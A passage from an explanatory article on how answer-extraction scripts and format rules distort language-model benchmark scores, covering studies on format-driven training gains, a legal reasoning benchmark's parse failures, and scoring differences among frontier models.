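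On MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, training raised the scores of four 7-billion-parameter base models by an average of 22.5 points when the public extractors were used, but by only 4.0 points with Lyu's extractor. About 82% of the reported gain therefore came from a change of format. The base models mostly stated their answers in the text, and training moved many of those answers into the box, where most of the public extractors look first. When language models read a sample of the replies instead, the share was 77%.

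The choice of extractor could even decide whether training seemed to help. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, four extractors gave these results for the same replies by Qwen2.5-7B and its trained successor:

| Extractor | Change after training, in points |
|---|---|
| Reads only the box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's extractor | +9.8 |
| Reads the box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| Looks for a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

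Lyu's own figure is too high here because the extractor missed answers that the base model wrote on a separate line. The "Answer:" rule is also unfair to both models, since the prompt never asked for an "Answer:" line. But a researcher who ran only one of these scripts would have no warning of these problems.

For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by a different method, only 2.1% of the reported gain came from format, because the base model already used the box when asked. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied some extractors to tests that their developers don't use them for. The 82% therefore doesn't estimate how much published results exaggerate. But it does show that Strozzi's fine-tuned model, which rose from a score of 0 out of 200, is an extreme case of a more common problem.

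### A last place that was mostly deserved

*Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) compares nine models on three legal tests, with five kinds of prompt and three samples of questions for each. Nemotron-9B, one of the larger open models, came last with an average accuracy of 17.7%. On average, 16.4% of its replies contained no valid label. Vaddi counted these parse errors as wrong answers and concludes that they explain much of the model's poor performance.

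Parse failures could have lowered Nemotron's rank by one place at most. If every reply that failed to parse had been correct, Nemotron would have averaged 34.1%, above Llama 3.2 3B in eighth place (29.2%) but below Claude 3.5 Haiku in seventh (35.3%).

Parse failures did matter on individual tests such as ContractNLI, in which models decide whether a contract clause supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Nemotron scored 30.5%, but 29.8% of its replies couldn't be parsed. Its accuracy on the remaining replies was about 43%, slightly above Llama 3.2 3B's 41%. To match Llama on the full test, Nemotron would have needed about 35% of the unparsed replies to be right. Guessing among the three labels gives 33%, so the order of these two models is uncertain.

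Changing the prompt raised Nemotron's score far more than any rescoring could. On ContractNLI, it scored 10.1% when asked for a direct answer and 54.4% when asked to reason step by step, which put it level with Llama 3.1 8B and 11 points ahead of Llama 3.2 3B. The step-by-step prompt also had a limit of 512 tokens instead of 128, which may have mattered as much as the instruction to reason.

CaseHOLD asks the model to pick one of five legal holdings labelled A to E. Nemotron's accuracy was 20.4%, about what guessing would give, but only 0.4% of its replies failed to parse, so parse failures can't explain the low score. That failure rate may be misleading, though, because Vaddi's parser took the first valid label when a reply contained several. A rambling reply that mentioned option A first could be scored as a wrong answer instead of a parse failure.

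The first-label rule might also explain why asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's CaseHOLD accuracy from 64.9% to 27.7%, although practically none of its replies failed to parse. The same request raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 34.3% to 53.7%, moving it from eighth place to first. Vaddi suggests that most models lose track of the answer format while they reason. But a reply that rules out A before correctly choosing D would also lose credit under the first-label rule. Reading a few dozen of Qwen's replies would show which explanation is right.

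### Current frontier models

None of the 36 models in the Gisserot-Boukhlef study is a frontier model, and its 2,048-token limit is very short for models that reason at length, so its failure rates and rank changes shouldn't be applied to the strongest current systems. Berriche and colleagues included two recent commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. The researchers applied three extraction rules to the same replies to RedSage-Bench's 30,000 multiple-choice questions.

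| Model | Reply is exactly the letter | Reply starts with the letter | Text pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 8B | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 |

Changing the scoring rule moved the two commercial models' scores by less than a point, but raised RedSage-Qwen3's from 10.8% to 86.0%. The change still reversed the order of the commercial models. GPT-5.4 leads Sonnet by 0.2 points when the reply must be exactly the letter, but Sonnet leads by 0.6 when the reply only has to start with the letter. Each score has a sampling uncertainty of roughly 0.4 points, so neither lead is strong evidence that one model is better. Among frontier models, format errors mostly affect comparisons where the scores are already too close to rank the models reliably.

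Wang and colleagues' comparison of APIs and chat websites supports the same conclusion. Even if all 71 replies that their scorer couldn't parse had come from one of the seven systems, that system's score would have changed by at most about half a point.

A setup mistake can still ruin a frontier model's score. SecEval, another cybersecurity benchmark, allows only five tokens for an answer, but the service that Berriche and colleagues used for GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The script saved the error messages as replies, counted stray letters in some of them as answers, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%, the lowest of the ten models. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

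Matching errors could also affect stronger models, because these errors depend on how a model writes its answers and on the script. In the Qwen-3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model lost far more points to them than the 4-billion-parameter model did. A frontier model that often bolds its final answer or repeats the option's text would lose just as much under a script that compares the whole line with a single letter. These losses are easy to spot when a strong model scores far below its usual level, but harder to notice when they affect one reply in a hundred, which is enough to change the order of two leading models.
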